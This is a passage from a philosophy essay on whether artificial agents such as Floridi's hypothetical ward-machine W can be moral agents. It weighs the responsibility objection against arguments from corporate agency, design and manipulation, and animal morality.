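The objection from intentions may support the responsibility objection rather than compete with it. Johnson connects the two when she writes that moral responsibility makes no sense where behaviour is involuntary, as a reflex or a sneeze is. An objector could use this to support the second premise of the responsibility objection. If W never intends anything, killing the patient was like a sneeze, and it would be out of place to blame W for it.

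But she can also reach her conclusion without mentioning blame. If W intended nothing, it didn't act, and something that never acts is not a moral agent. If Floridi showed that a moral agent need not be open to blame, the responsibility objection would lose its first premise and fail, but Johnson could still deny that W had done anything. So although Floridi and Sanders's diagnosis explains why the missing intention matters to her, hers is a rival objection, which others can use as a ground for the responsibility objection.

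She also objects to the way they set up the hospital case. In her view, a level of abstraction is irrelevant to this debate if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. The camera's level does this because it doesn't show that someone built W and someone else put it on the ward. She argues that the ability to learn makes no difference either. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm (a piece of malicious software) in each and learns better ways of breaking in. Its designer may no longer know exactly how it works, but it still learns as somebody programmed it to learn, and it never acts alone, because the designer and the user act with it.

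Floridi could answer that H also had parents, teachers and an employer, whom the camera doesn't show either. Johnson would say that an artefact, unlike a person, exists and works as it does because human beings meant it to, and she worries that calling it an independent agent draws attention away from those people. Her point is a reason to look at more than the camera shows, but it doesn't by itself prove that W, seen in its full setting, is not one of the agents.

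### How recent writers order the objections

Recent writers do not commonly start from this ranking. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri list the objections from goals, intentionality and free will as the most important criticisms of Floridi, and omit responsibility. After weighing his answers, they side with the standard account, which requires a moral agent to have mental states, and they draw on Johnson for the difference between acting and merely behaving.

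*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) focuses on consciousness. Semler says that many views of moral agency require it, openly or tacitly, and she argues against the requirement. She instead discusses four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Responsibility isn't one of the four, but she defends the idea that something with these capacities and no consciousness could be morally responsible. The order in an undated essay, *Are current AIs moral agents?*, is closer to that of Floridi and Sanders. The essay rejects the argument that machines can't be moral agents because they feel no pleasure or pain, and argues instead that they can't bear moral responsibility.

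Writers disagree partly because they have different aims. Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate in 2020 and found that most of it concerned mind, action, metaphysics and knowledge. They wanted philosophers to ask instead how far artificial systems should be included in practices such as ascribing responsibility. Someone could accept this proposal about which question to pursue and still think the intentional objection is the better argument. Psychologists have a practical reason to consider blame. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) cover 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents. They also treat blame as a possible sign of that perception, because researchers only recently developed a direct measure of it.

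*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses responsibility to separate two meanings of "artificial moral agent". In the substantial sense, such an agent has rights and responsibilities. Other writers use the term in a less demanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, which doesn't raise questions of responsibility or rights. The responsibility objector could accept that an email filter is an artificial moral agent in this less demanding sense. But Floridi claims more, because he wants to put the filter in the same class of moral agents as human beings.

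## What the objection adds to the claim that machines lack a mind

A sceptic could say that the responsibility objection adds nothing to the objection from intentional states. Floridi thinks an agent is responsible for an act only if it had the right intentional states, and he and Sanders say that machines' lack of a psychology is why we don't blame them. If that is the whole explanation, the objector is arguing that W has no mind, so nobody can properly blame it, and therefore it isn't a moral agent. He could apparently drop the step about blame, as Johnson does when she denies that a thing without intentions ever acts.

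The usual arguments against machine responsibility make this worry more pressing. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) describe a common strategy, which is to pick a capacity, suggest that moral responsibility requires it, and argue that robots lack it. Dennett, for instance, requires higher-order intentional states, such as wanting to be rid of a desire. Raffaele Rodogno requires feelings and a grasp of when they are appropriate, and Christian Neuhäuser doubts that robots can evaluate actions from a moral point of view. All of these are capacities of a mind. Hakli and Mäkelä think the strategy is good, but they note that roboticists can easily reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots.

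The reasons for a verdict are still different from the verdict. A court may refuse to enforce a contract because someone forged the signature, because the signer was eight years old or because he signed at gunpoint. These are facts about the signing, but in refusing, the court tells the parties what they can demand of each other. Similarly, someone who says that W has no beliefs or wants is describing W, while someone who says that nobody can properly blame W is telling the patient's family that resentment would be inappropriate. To get from the first claim to the second, he must also hold that blame is appropriate only towards things with beliefs and wants. Examining W could not establish this, because it is a claim about blame.

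The objector then uses openness to blame as the test of moral agency. Floridi accepts that W has no psychology and isn't open to blame, but still calls it a moral agent. Their disagreement can't be about whether W has a mind, so the objection must add something to the claim that it lacks one.

The difference between the lack-of-responsibility objection and the claim that machines lack a mind might not matter in practice. The two would always give the same result if everything with a fully developed mind, and nothing else, were open to blame. To show that they can give different results, someone has to find something that is responsible without a mind, or something that has a fully developed mind but isn't responsible. Babies and dogs aren't examples of the latter, because although they have minds of some kind, nobody thinks they have every capacity of an adult human.

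### Can a company be to blame?

In 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures, but the courts held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the disaster. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit and suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap. He also warns that a gap doesn't show that there is anything to fill it. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly anyone is responsible, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible, and a company can be responsible only if it has the right capacities.

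List and Pettit set out those capacities in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, which quotes them, an agent can be held responsible if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Normative significance**: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. **Judgmental capacity**: it has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge the options in those terms.
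3. **Relevant control**: it has the control it needs to choose between the options.

Suppose a ferry company must decide whether to fit an alarm that warns the captain when the bow doors are open. Passengers may drown if the company decides badly. It can commission a safety report and discuss what it owes its passengers, and it has the money and authority to order the alarm. The company seems to meet all three conditions for responsibility, although it has no brain and, as far as anyone knows, no consciousness.

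"The company judged" isn't always shorthand for what the directors judged. Suppose the company's rule is to fit an alarm if and only if the danger is serious, the alarm is reliable and the company can afford it. The three directors vote on each of these questions separately.

| | Is the danger serious? | Is the alarm reliable? | Can the company afford it? | Should the company fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
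| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company, by majority on each question and then by its rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company is committed to fitting the alarm, although every director thinks it shouldn't be fitted. List refers to formal results showing that if a group is to have consistent views, its view on an issue can't in general depend only on what its members think about that issue. In extreme cases like this one, no member shares the group's view.

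So a judgement can belong to a company without belonging to any one person, but it doesn't follow that something can be responsible with no mind at all. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. The ferry company has beliefs and goals by that standard. If "W has no mind" means that W isn't conscious, a responsible company shows that something can be responsible without being conscious. If it means that W has no beliefs or goals, the company is no counterexample, because it has both.

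### From companies to machines

List adapts the three conditions to apply to both companies and artificial intelligence. The agent must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond appropriately to them; have the information it needs for those judgements, or reasonable access to it; and have control over its choice. He calls the first capacity "moral agency", using the term more narrowly than "being able to do right or wrong". He assumes that the conditions, perhaps after some adjustment, are necessary and sufficient. Animals with goals don't meet the conditions because they can't make moral judgements.

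A well-run company makes such judgements through its procedures, for example in an ethics committee. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable" because people can challenge its actions by giving it reasons, and it can give reasons in return. List sees no conceptual barrier to a machine doing the same. He even suggests treating companies as artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware, which would already make corporate responsibility a form of machine responsibility. Whether a particular system meets the conditions is an empirical question, and in 2021 List did not claim that any truly conversable machine existed.

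Dai applies the original conditions to more recent systems and finds that these systems don't meet them. When a model trained on images and text directs a robot arm to move a bowl to a sink, it isn't clear that the arm faces a morally significant choice or can judge one. A language model is a harder case, because someone could argue that whenever it answers a question, it chooses between possible texts, can evaluate which is better, and controls which one it produces. Dai replies that a system may represent one action as better than another and still lack the control to take the better one. For example, a chatbot might correctly describe what a hospital owes a patient but be unable to act on it.

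W has some control over the ward, since it can change a treatment that isn't working. But nothing in Floridi's description suggests that it can judge that killing the patient would be wrong. By List's standard, then, W isn't fit to be held responsible, because it lacks a capacity that most people would regard as mental. Anyone who uses List's conditions to defend the second premise, that no artificial agent is open to praise and blame, is still relying on a claim about what machines can't do.

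### The people inside the company

Companies are also made up of people, who have minds and are themselves responsible for things. An objector can say that the ferry company responds to reasons only because its directors and staff do. List allows that this may be true, but he thinks it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, provided that it does. A machine has no human members to supply the capacity to respond to reasons, so engineers would have to produce it another way.

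That answer leaves the possibility open but gives little reason to think anyone could realise it. All the companies we hold responsible contain people who can understand an accusation, so they are poor evidence about things that contain no people. A human being consists of cells that understand nothing, but together the cells produce a person with a mind, so she isn't an example of responsibility without one.

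Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible but argues that machines can't, at least if they have ordinary designs. He compares designing an artificial entity with covertly manipulating a person. The maker decides what the entity will want and how it will pursue those goals, and the entity can't choose outside those limits. Companies have designers too, but their founders don't design the directors. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers, whatever the founders wanted. Developers and users can alter a machine, but Courtenage argues that their freedom doesn't become the machine's because they aren't parts of it.

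Hakli and Mäkelä go further and argue that holding even a company responsible in its own right would be unfair. Its members create it for their own purpose, which becomes the core of its values. The members also set up its decision procedure, and it can act only when they intentionally do their parts. On this view, a company that reaches a conclusion none of its members holds is still under their control, because they designed it to work that way.

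The alarm vote shows a limit to this argument. The three directors chose the procedure, but all of them might be dismayed by the result. List holds members responsible for what a company does only to the extent that they carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it, and he thinks their combined responsibility may fall short of what the harm seems to call for. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that the directors could have changed the procedure or refused to order the alarm. The dispute is about how much control a person needs over an outcome to be responsible for all of it, but companies are an awkward model for machines whichever side is right.

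Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that a company always depends on what its members do, whereas a robot can operate for long periods without anyone controlling it. So they need a different argument against robot responsibility, which they draw from the philosopher Alfred Mele's work on autonomy.

### Ann and Beth

By autonomy Mele means governing oneself by one's own values. This is far more than Floridi and Sanders require of an artificial agent, which is the ability to change state. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly every minute. Beth cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking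 of values and remove any competing values. Neither woman knows what was done. Beth now loves the long hours, and on critical reflection she approves of her new life, just as Ann does of hers.

Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in how they became who they are. His account is therefore history-sensitive, so two people with the same values and powers of reflection could differ in whether they govern themselves.

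He states one condition more exactly, using "pro-attitude" to mean any value, preference or desire in favour of something. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if a person's psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she is compelled to have a pro-attitude over a period, she holds it authentically during that period only if she arranged the compulsion herself. Beth's devotion to work fails this condition, though it might have passed if she had hired the brainwashers to cure her of idleness.

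The case concerns autonomy, but it extends easily to blame. Suppose Beth misses her sister's wedding to finish a paper. Her sister is furious until she finds out about the brainwashers, then her anger shifts to the dean. Beth has an adult mind, knows why her sister is hurt and can explain her decision, but it now seems wrong to resent her for it. The brainwashing doesn't excuse everything she does. If she drives past an injured cyclist, and the brainwashers left her concern for strangers alone, she is as much to blame as anyone else.

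Beth's case also raises a difficulty for List's conditions. He gives brainwashed people as an example of agents who lack the information they need, but Beth knows when the wedding is and what her absence will mean. She can also judge the choice and has control over it in the ordinary sense. If she isn't responsible for missing the wedding, List needs to add a condition about an agent's history. Courtenage complains that an approach like List's, which looks at observable behaviour, can't detect covert manipulation. That is slightly unfair, because List treats behaviour as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. But his conditions do leave out history, and so does the camera's record of H and W.

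### The argument from design

Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that people think a moral agent needs. It would be conscious, have emotions and beliefs, and want some of its desires to be different. It would foresee the consequences of its actions, examine its own values and adopt those it found best supported by reasons. They still deny that such a robot would necessarily be responsible because, in their view, responsibility also depends on where these capacities came from.

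One difference between the robot and Beth is that it had no earlier values for anyone to remove. Mele deals with this by imagining a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. The devil doesn't override the agent's control over its mental life, because it had none when he made it. Mele nevertheless says that its values are compelled, and he extends the point to an agent whose values someone engineers after it comes into existence but before it can control its own mental life. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

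1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on values that it was compelled to have, unless it arranged the compulsion itself.
3. A robot can't act or learn unless its makers give it some basic goal.
4. The robot can't shed this goal and didn't arrange to have it, so the goal is compelled.
5. Therefore the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of this goal is undermined.

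The argument is meant to cover machines that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a formula called a reward function scores the results to guide its learning. The program may behave in ways its designers could not predict, but they chose the reward function, which Hakli and Mäkelä regard as the robot's most basic pro-attitude. Courtenage argues similarly that a machine that rewrites its own code decides what to change by following its original design, so it never gets outside that design to judge it freely.

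Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and extends it to people and machines working together. Some philosophers hold that a surgeon and a surgical robot, for example, could form a single hybrid agent, with the robot bearing part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either. It doesn't follow that the surgeon is responsible for everything. They also observe that the designers, owners and users of a learning machine may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility traditionally requires, so there may be harms for which nobody is to blame.

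Having a reward function doesn't show that a robot has a goal it can't drop. A reward function often works only during training. Engineers can then switch it off, and the program goes on doing what it learned to do. It is a further question whether the trained program wants what the function rewarded, or wants anything. The fourth step is also in some tension with what Hakli and Mäkelä have granted. If the robot can examine its values and drop those it finds badly supported, the goal it can't drop must be more basic than these. Perhaps it is only a concern to act for good reasons. A woman who can't stop caring whether her reasons are good is no less responsible because of it.

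Another difficulty is that, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out, Mele doesn't require the source of a compulsion to be an agent. Many parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried, and they didn't arrange to be that way. If evolution compelled them to care, a mother who lies to the police to protect her son is acting on a compelled value, but we would still usually hold her responsible for the lie. If compulsion undermined responsibility only when it came from an agent, a robot produced by artificial evolution, whose values nobody chose, might escape the argument.

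Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate part of this. They accept that genes and upbringing may determine a human's character, but say that the kind of determination is what matters. They suggest that robots can in practice get their characters only through a kind that resembles manipulation. But the comparison with the mother shows that they need to explain how this kind differs. Their 2016 paper presents the argument as support for a common intuition, without claiming to settle whether robots can be responsible. By 2019 they conclude more firmly that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

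### Can designed agents be responsible?

The philosopher Seyed Zacharus Gudmunsen once held a view fairly close to theirs. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen argued that designed systems generally aren't autonomous and so aren't responsible, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. The thesis recommended letting artificial agents evolve into moral agents. Gudmunsen also included responsibility in the definition of a moral agent, as the responsibility objector does, along with the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons.

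In *Designing responsible agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), Gudmunsen replies directly to Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Philosophers of free will have long discussed "design cases", in which an imaginary agent seems not to be responsible because someone designed it. The agent that Mele's devil creates is an example. Philosophers have also developed several replies to such cases, and Gudmunsen considers what each would mean for machines. Each reply leaves room for a responsible designed agent, but some constrain the designer much more tightly than others.

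The constraints would differ because philosophers disagree about whether the source of an agent's values matters. Some think that only an agent's present make-up matters, so engineers have to give a robot the right capacities but can ignore where its values came from. These philosophers have to say that Beth is responsible for missing the wedding, though they could explain our reluctance to blame her as sympathy for what the dean did to her. For someone who agrees with Mele about Beth, the right values and the ability to reflect on them may not be enough. The robot may also need to have formed its values by a process that gave it some control over them, or at least to be able to abandon them.

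That requirement may conflict with the reason for building the machine. Courtenage points out that people who pay for a machine want some assurance that it will do what they want, and a design provides this by restricting the machine's choices. A hospital wouldn't buy a nursing robot that might decide to do mathematics instead of nursing. But he also allows that a design could be so general that it influences the machine too little to remove its responsibility. He imagines a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets. He doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to measure it, but if there is one, design doesn't always rule out responsibility.

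Gudmunsen's conclusion is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that any existing machine is responsible. A machine that understands nothing about right and wrong may be exempt from blame for that reason alone. But the conclusion does mean that an objector can't just point out that every artificial agent has a maker to defend the sweeping version of the second premise, that no artificial agent could ever be open to praise and blame.

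### Upbringing and design

Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story that helps with the comparison, though they use it for a different purpose. A tyrannical soldier raises his son to share his beliefs and values. The son becomes a mercenary and kills for a living. After a couple of years he begins to feel uneasy, reflects on his life and gives up almost everything he had valued. He becomes a peace activist and tries to make amends. Hakli and Mäkelä find this perfectly plausible for a human being and ask whether we can even imagine it happening to a robot.

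The father set out to produce a certain kind of person as deliberately as an engineer designs a machine. Like the robot, the boy had no developed values of his own at the start. But he was able to reject what his father had taught him. He was also presumably responsible for the killings he committed before he changed his mind, since otherwise he would have nothing to make amends for. His ability to change seems to have been enough to make him responsible, even before he used it. If engineers built a robot with the same ability, it is hard to see why its programming would exempt it from responsibility when his indoctrination didn't exempt him.

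Raising a child typically differs from engineering a machine. Upbringing takes years, and the child takes part in forming her own values. A girl does this when she argues with her father about whether it is fair to send her to bed before her brother, and sometimes she changes his values too. Teachers, friends and books also influence her in ways he did not plan. An engineer may be able to install a value in one step, with no chance of an argument, and copy it into a thousand machines.

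But these are differences of degree. A child who grows up in an isolated sect may hear only one view of the world, while a machine could learn from thousands of people who disagree. What the learner does with the lessons also matters. Gudmunsen argued in a thesis that a machine might respond to moral reasons but not be responsible, because it relied on moral deference, or other people's judgements of what is right. The same worry applies to a son who always does what his father calls right and has never considered whether he agrees.

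It doesn't seem decisive either that somebody chose a character in advance. Suppose parents select an embryo because a reliable test predicts that the child will be ambitious. At forty, their daughter ruins a rival by falsely accusing him of fraud. When the rival learns about the test, he has no obvious reason to stop resenting her, even if he thinks her parents were foolish. List makes a related point about machines by comparing their designers to parents. Parents help to shape who their child becomes, but the child grows up to be a separate agent, and they aren't normally responsible for what he does as an adult. Similarly, designing a machine doesn't automatically make someone responsible for everything it does.

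Evidence that the daughter couldn't have questioned or resisted her ambition would change the rival's mind. But this would be evidence about her mind as it is now. So when an objector says that a robot isn't responsible because it can't revise the goals its makers gave it, he is partly back to claiming that it lacks a mental capacity. He would have to admit that the robot's mind wasn't complete after all.

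An agent's history still matters somewhat, though. Ann may be no more able than Beth to give up her devotion to philosophy, since they now have the same psychology. If Ann is still responsible for the weddings she misses, it must be because her devotion grew out of her own life and choices. That wouldn't be true of a robot with equally fixed values if engineers had installed them before it could think. The argument from design is most plausible in this case, and depends least on any defect in the robot's mind.

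### The cost of doing without claims about minds

For existing machines, an objector hardly needs the argument from design. If W can't judge that killing the patient would be wrong, that is a good reason not to blame it, whoever gave it its goals. The objection differs from the claim that W lacks a mind because its test of moral agency is how people should respond to W. But the objector's evidence that W fails this test is still mostly about W's mind.

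The argument from design would matter more if engineers built a machine with no obvious mental deficiency. But the argument would then make it harder to believe the objection's first premise, that a moral agent must be open to praise and blame. Imagine a hospital's owners commission a robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant, and have its makers give it a desire to save money that it can't get rid of. The robot switches off a patient's ventilator to free the bed. It knows that she will die and that killing her is wrong, and it feels some guilt afterwards. Suppose Hakli and Mäkelä are right that the robot's history makes it inappropriate to blame it. They would conclude that it isn't a moral agent. But it understood that the act was wrong and did it anyway, so it seems at least as natural to say that the robot did wrong and its makers are to blame.

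Courtenage describes design as a permanent excuse. A person with an excuse is ordinarily still a moral agent, like the doctor with the faulty chart. An excuse that covers everything a robot will ever do makes the robot as unfit for blame as an exemption would, but it isn't obvious that it also makes the robot unable to do wrong. Objectors who argue that machines lack a mind avoid this problem, because few people think something that understands nothing can do wrong. The less objectors rely on claims about minds to show that machines are unfit for blame, the more they need a separate argument that anything unfit for blame can't be a moral agent.

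## First premise: must every moral agent be open to praise and blame?

Floridi and Sanders mainly reply to the objection by attacking its first premise. Floridi says the premise rests on the juridical fallacy of reducing all moral assessment to assigning responsibility. He thinks much moral assessment only requires people to know whose action it was.

This is plainly true of moral talk in general. People call a famine terrible or a tax unfair without blaming anyone. But these judgements don't need a moral agent either, since a famine is just as terrible if drought alone caused it. To undermine the first premise, Floridi needs something that can do right or wrong but that nobody could ever properly praise or blame for anything. His three examples are young children, a search-and-rescue dog and Oedipus.

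Floridi also has a more abstract argument. Blaming is itself an action, and whoever is blamed is its patient. So when an objector asks whether anyone could blame W for a death on the ward, Floridi thinks the objector has stopped asking about W as the agent of one action and started asking about W as the possible patient of another. But whether someone is open to blame depends partly on what she can do. A newborn can receive pain, comfort and medicine, but it isn't a fit target for blame because it can't yet do the sort of thing that people blame one another for.

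### Children who are not yet responsible

Parents tell small children that hitting is wrong and sharing is kind before anyone would hold the children responsible for what they do. Floridi thinks good parents should do this, and infers that they already see the child as a source of moral actions. He adds that such children are not yet subject to moral evaluation, which is odd because he has just called what the parents do moral evaluation. Presumably he means that the parents judge what the child did without holding the child responsible for it.

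The objector's best answer is that parents correct children in order to make them responsible. Strawson, quoted in Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024), wrote that young children are "potentially and increasingly capable" of holding the full range of moral attitudes and of being their objects. He described parents' treatment of them as a compromise that keeps shifting from the objective attitude towards the attitudes adults take to one another. Delon similarly suggests that we turn children into members of the moral community by evaluating their motives before we can hold them responsible. On this view, correcting children doesn't show that they are already moral agents, just as answering a baby's babble as if it were conversation helps teach the baby to talk but doesn't show that it already can.

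Floridi could reply that the purpose of a remark doesn't settle whether it is true. A mother may tell her son that he was unkind to the cat in order to improve him, and he may still have been unkind. That is fair, but it matters in which cases the remark is true. If a four-year-old pulls the cat's tail because he enjoys the noise it makes, he was unkind, and his mother may reasonably be a little cross with him. If a ten-month-old baby grabs the same tail, she just opens his fingers. She might still say "unkind", but nobody would think she was stating a fact about what he did. The younger the child, the weaker the case for calling the act wrong, and the case for blaming him weakens with it. Floridi needs an age at which a child's act can be wrong though the child can't be blamed for it, and he doesn't give one. He seems to see the difficulty, since he offers the dog as an example for readers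 who regard children as an exception because they are potentially responsible.

### The rescue dog

Search-and-rescue dogs learn to track missing people and often help save lives. Floridi concedes that the work is a game to the dog and that nobody could hold it morally responsible. He also sets aside the praise and rewards it gets. But he says the dog is still a moral agent because it is the source of a morally good action.

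Suppose such a dog follows a scent to a skier under the snow because its handler rewards it with a rubber ball. The next winter, the handler takes it out with a gang hunting a witness. The dog searches just as eagerly and is just as pleased with the ball. By Floridi's principle, it has now been the source of a good action and an evil one, yet nothing has changed for the dog. Only the people's purposes differed, and we would ordinarily say that the people had done right or wrong.

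A human guide deceived by the gang might also behave the same way on both occasions. But he differs from the dog in two ways: somebody could have told him who the men were, which would have given him a reason to turn back, and we can ask whether he should have guessed.

An avalanche transceiver, the small radio that skiers carry so that others can find them, also plays a crucial part in many rescues. Floridi wouldn't call it a moral agent, because it fails his criteria for agency, which the dog meets. The case for calling the dog a moral agent therefore rests on the principle in dispute, that an agent that causes some good is a moral agent. Someone who doesn't already accept that principle will agree that the dog is an agent and did the skier a great deal of good, but deny that this makes it a moral agent.

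The skier's gratitude doesn't settle the matter either. If gratitude is a response to goodwill, as Strawson thought, then the dog may have shown some, but that would make it open to a kind of praise. If the dog showed none, the skier's feeling is closer to a sailor's affection for the boat that brought him home.

### Oedipus

In the Greek legend, Oedipus hears a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and he leaves home to prevent it. He doesn't know that the couple who raised him are not his parents. On the road he quarrels with a stranger, who is his father, and kills him. Later he marries the man's widow, who is his mother. Floridi calls Oedipus a moral agent without responsibility. Oedipus did his best to avoid the evil and is still its only source, and for Floridi the tension between these two facts makes the story tragic.

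But Oedipus is an adult of sound mind with an excuse, because he didn't know who the two people were. That excuses him for killing his father and marrying his mother, but not obviously for killing a stranger in a quarrel on the road, for which he may well be to blame. We can also ask whether a man who knew of that prophecy should have been more careful about killing men older than himself. Such questions would make no sense about something that was never open to blame.

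Oedipus therefore satisfies the first premise, which requires only that a moral agent be open to praise and blame in principle. He and the doctor whose chart left out the allergy both show that a moral agent can innocently cause something terrible, which the objector never denied.

The tragedy of Oedipus lends the objection some support. Oedipus blinds himself when he learns what he has done, and only someone who can find out what he did and see it as terrible can be a tragic figure in this way. If W kills a patient, records a failed treatment and revises its procedures, the death is dreadful, but W isn't a tragic figure like Oedipus because it doesn't see what it did as terrible.

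### Rowlands's moral subjects

The rescue dog is the only one of Floridi's examples that could never have been open to blame, but it is a poor example because the dog is playing. The philosopher Mark Rowlands gives a better one, in which a dog wove through traffic on a busy highway in Chile and dragged to safety another dog that a vehicle had knocked unconscious. Delon adds the case of Grace, an elephant who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when she couldn't. These are anecdotes, as Delon says, but laboratory and field studies provide growing evidence of similar behaviour.

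In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Rowlands argues that some animals act for moral reasons. He attributes to the Chilean dog an emotion with moral content, not the thought "this is bad". Roughly, an emotion has moral content if some moral claim must be true whenever the emotion is not misguided. If the dog's alarm was not misguided, its companion's plight really was bad, even though the dog could never have considered that claim. Rowlands also requires that the animal be reliably sensitive to such features of a situation and that the emotion move it to act.

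Rowlands calls animals of this kind moral subjects. He reserves "moral agent" for those who understand what they are doing, its likely consequences and how to evaluate them. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he says that it makes no sense to hold animals responsible, and he thinks it was just silly for medieval courts to try animals and execute the ones they found guilty. Floridi describes the objector as holding that a moral agent could in principle stand trial, so Rowlands and the objector agree that animals are not moral agents.

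Rowlands argues against the old view that a creature controls its motives only if it can scrutinise them, and that only motives it controls can be moral. He says the appeal to control leads to a regress. If a creature doesn't control its motives until it has thoughts about them, it is hard to see how it controls those thoughts without further thoughts about them.

At first sight, this helps Floridi. Rowlands distinguishes the moral value of an action from the praiseworthiness of whoever did it. If the Chilean dog did something morally good out of concern for its companion, and praise would still be out of place, then we can sometimes judge conduct morally without assigning responsibility. It makes little difference that Rowlands doesn't call the dog a moral agent, because the two sides began by using that term for anything that can do right or wrong, and perhaps the dog did right.

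It helps Floridi much less with machines. The dog qualifies because another animal's distress moved it. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, a debate with the philosopher Tom Sorell, Rowlands agrees with Sorell that moral behaviour requires acting for certain kinds of reason, and that these reasons must produce the behaviour. Floridi and Sanders do not require this. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they were willing to count animals as moral agents without asking whether the animals had emotions or any mental states. Floridi grants that artificial agents have no psychology, so by Rowlands's standard W is not even a moral subject. Even if Rowlands has refuted the first premise, then, an objector could replace "open to praise and blame" with "able to act for moral reasons" and still exclude W.

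### Is there room for a middle category?

Delon doubts that there is a stable position between moral agents and creatures to which morality doesn't apply. The doubt starts from Quality of Will, a theory of responsibility that descends from Strawson. On this theory, people are responsible for an action when it expresses their goodwill, ill will or indifference. Goodwill can be a concern for whatever in fact makes an act right, even in someone who doesn't think of the act as right. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a friend and a person.

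If Huck earns credit in this way, it is hard to see why Grace doesn't. Delon concludes that Rowlands must either accept that some animals are responsible or admit that "acting for a moral reason" means less in their case than it seemed to. An objector can accept either result. Responsible animals are open to praise and blame, as the first premise requires, and animals that act for moral reasons only in a weaker sense may not be doing right or wrong at all.

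The dilemma depends on Quality of Will, as Delon says, but Rowlands hasn't committed himself to any theory of responsibility. Even under Quality of Will, the verdict on animals is open. Nomy Arpaly, whose version Delon uses, thinks a dog can't respond to moral reasons because its mind can't track such things as respect for persons.

Other writers divide along the same lines. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, argues that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but don't act for them. Ring also argues that Rowlands is wrong to deny animals responsibility, because he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that even human beings can only aim at. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, defends the middle position for different reasons than Rowlands does. Schrynemakers argues that animals select among their motives unconsciously, which gives them enough control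 to act morally, but that they aren't aware of their reasons as reasons, which deserving praise or blame requires. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, also separates moral agency from responsibility, and treats agency as a matter of degree.

Rowlands also gives a human example. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a small child, James Bulger, having planned that day to kill someone. Rowlands thinks they were too young to be responsible but that their motives were still evil. Delon replies that an English court did hold them responsible, and that if they really weren't, their motives may have been pathological rather than immoral. This reply seems right but incomplete. People who find the boys' motives evil may do so because they think ten-year-olds already know a good deal about what killing is, and such knowledge would also be a reason to blame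 the boys to some extent.

If Grace had walked past the dying matriarch, we could ask whether she deserved blame. Delon observes that if an animal can earn moral credit, it should also be able to deserve blame, but that people who write about animal morality rarely consider this and admire kind chimpanzees without blaming cruel ones. Some philosophers defend this asymmetry by arguing that blame requires the ability to have acted otherwise, while praise requires only acting for the right reason. On that view, Grace could be open to praise but not to blame.

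Perhaps, but the asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. If Grace had walked on, she would have been less kind, but few people would say she had failed to meet an obligation. An animal can be moved by what is good without having any obligations, and Rowlands's arguments are all about what moves animals.

### If nobody deserves blame

Rowlands's most extreme example is Hitler in a world where determinism is true and rules out all responsibility. He thinks people there might justifiably refuse to blame Hitler, but that it would be bizarre to deny that his motives were of a moral kind at all. Some philosophers believe we live in a world where nobody deserves blame. The best known is Derk Pereboom, who holds that what people do and how they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control.

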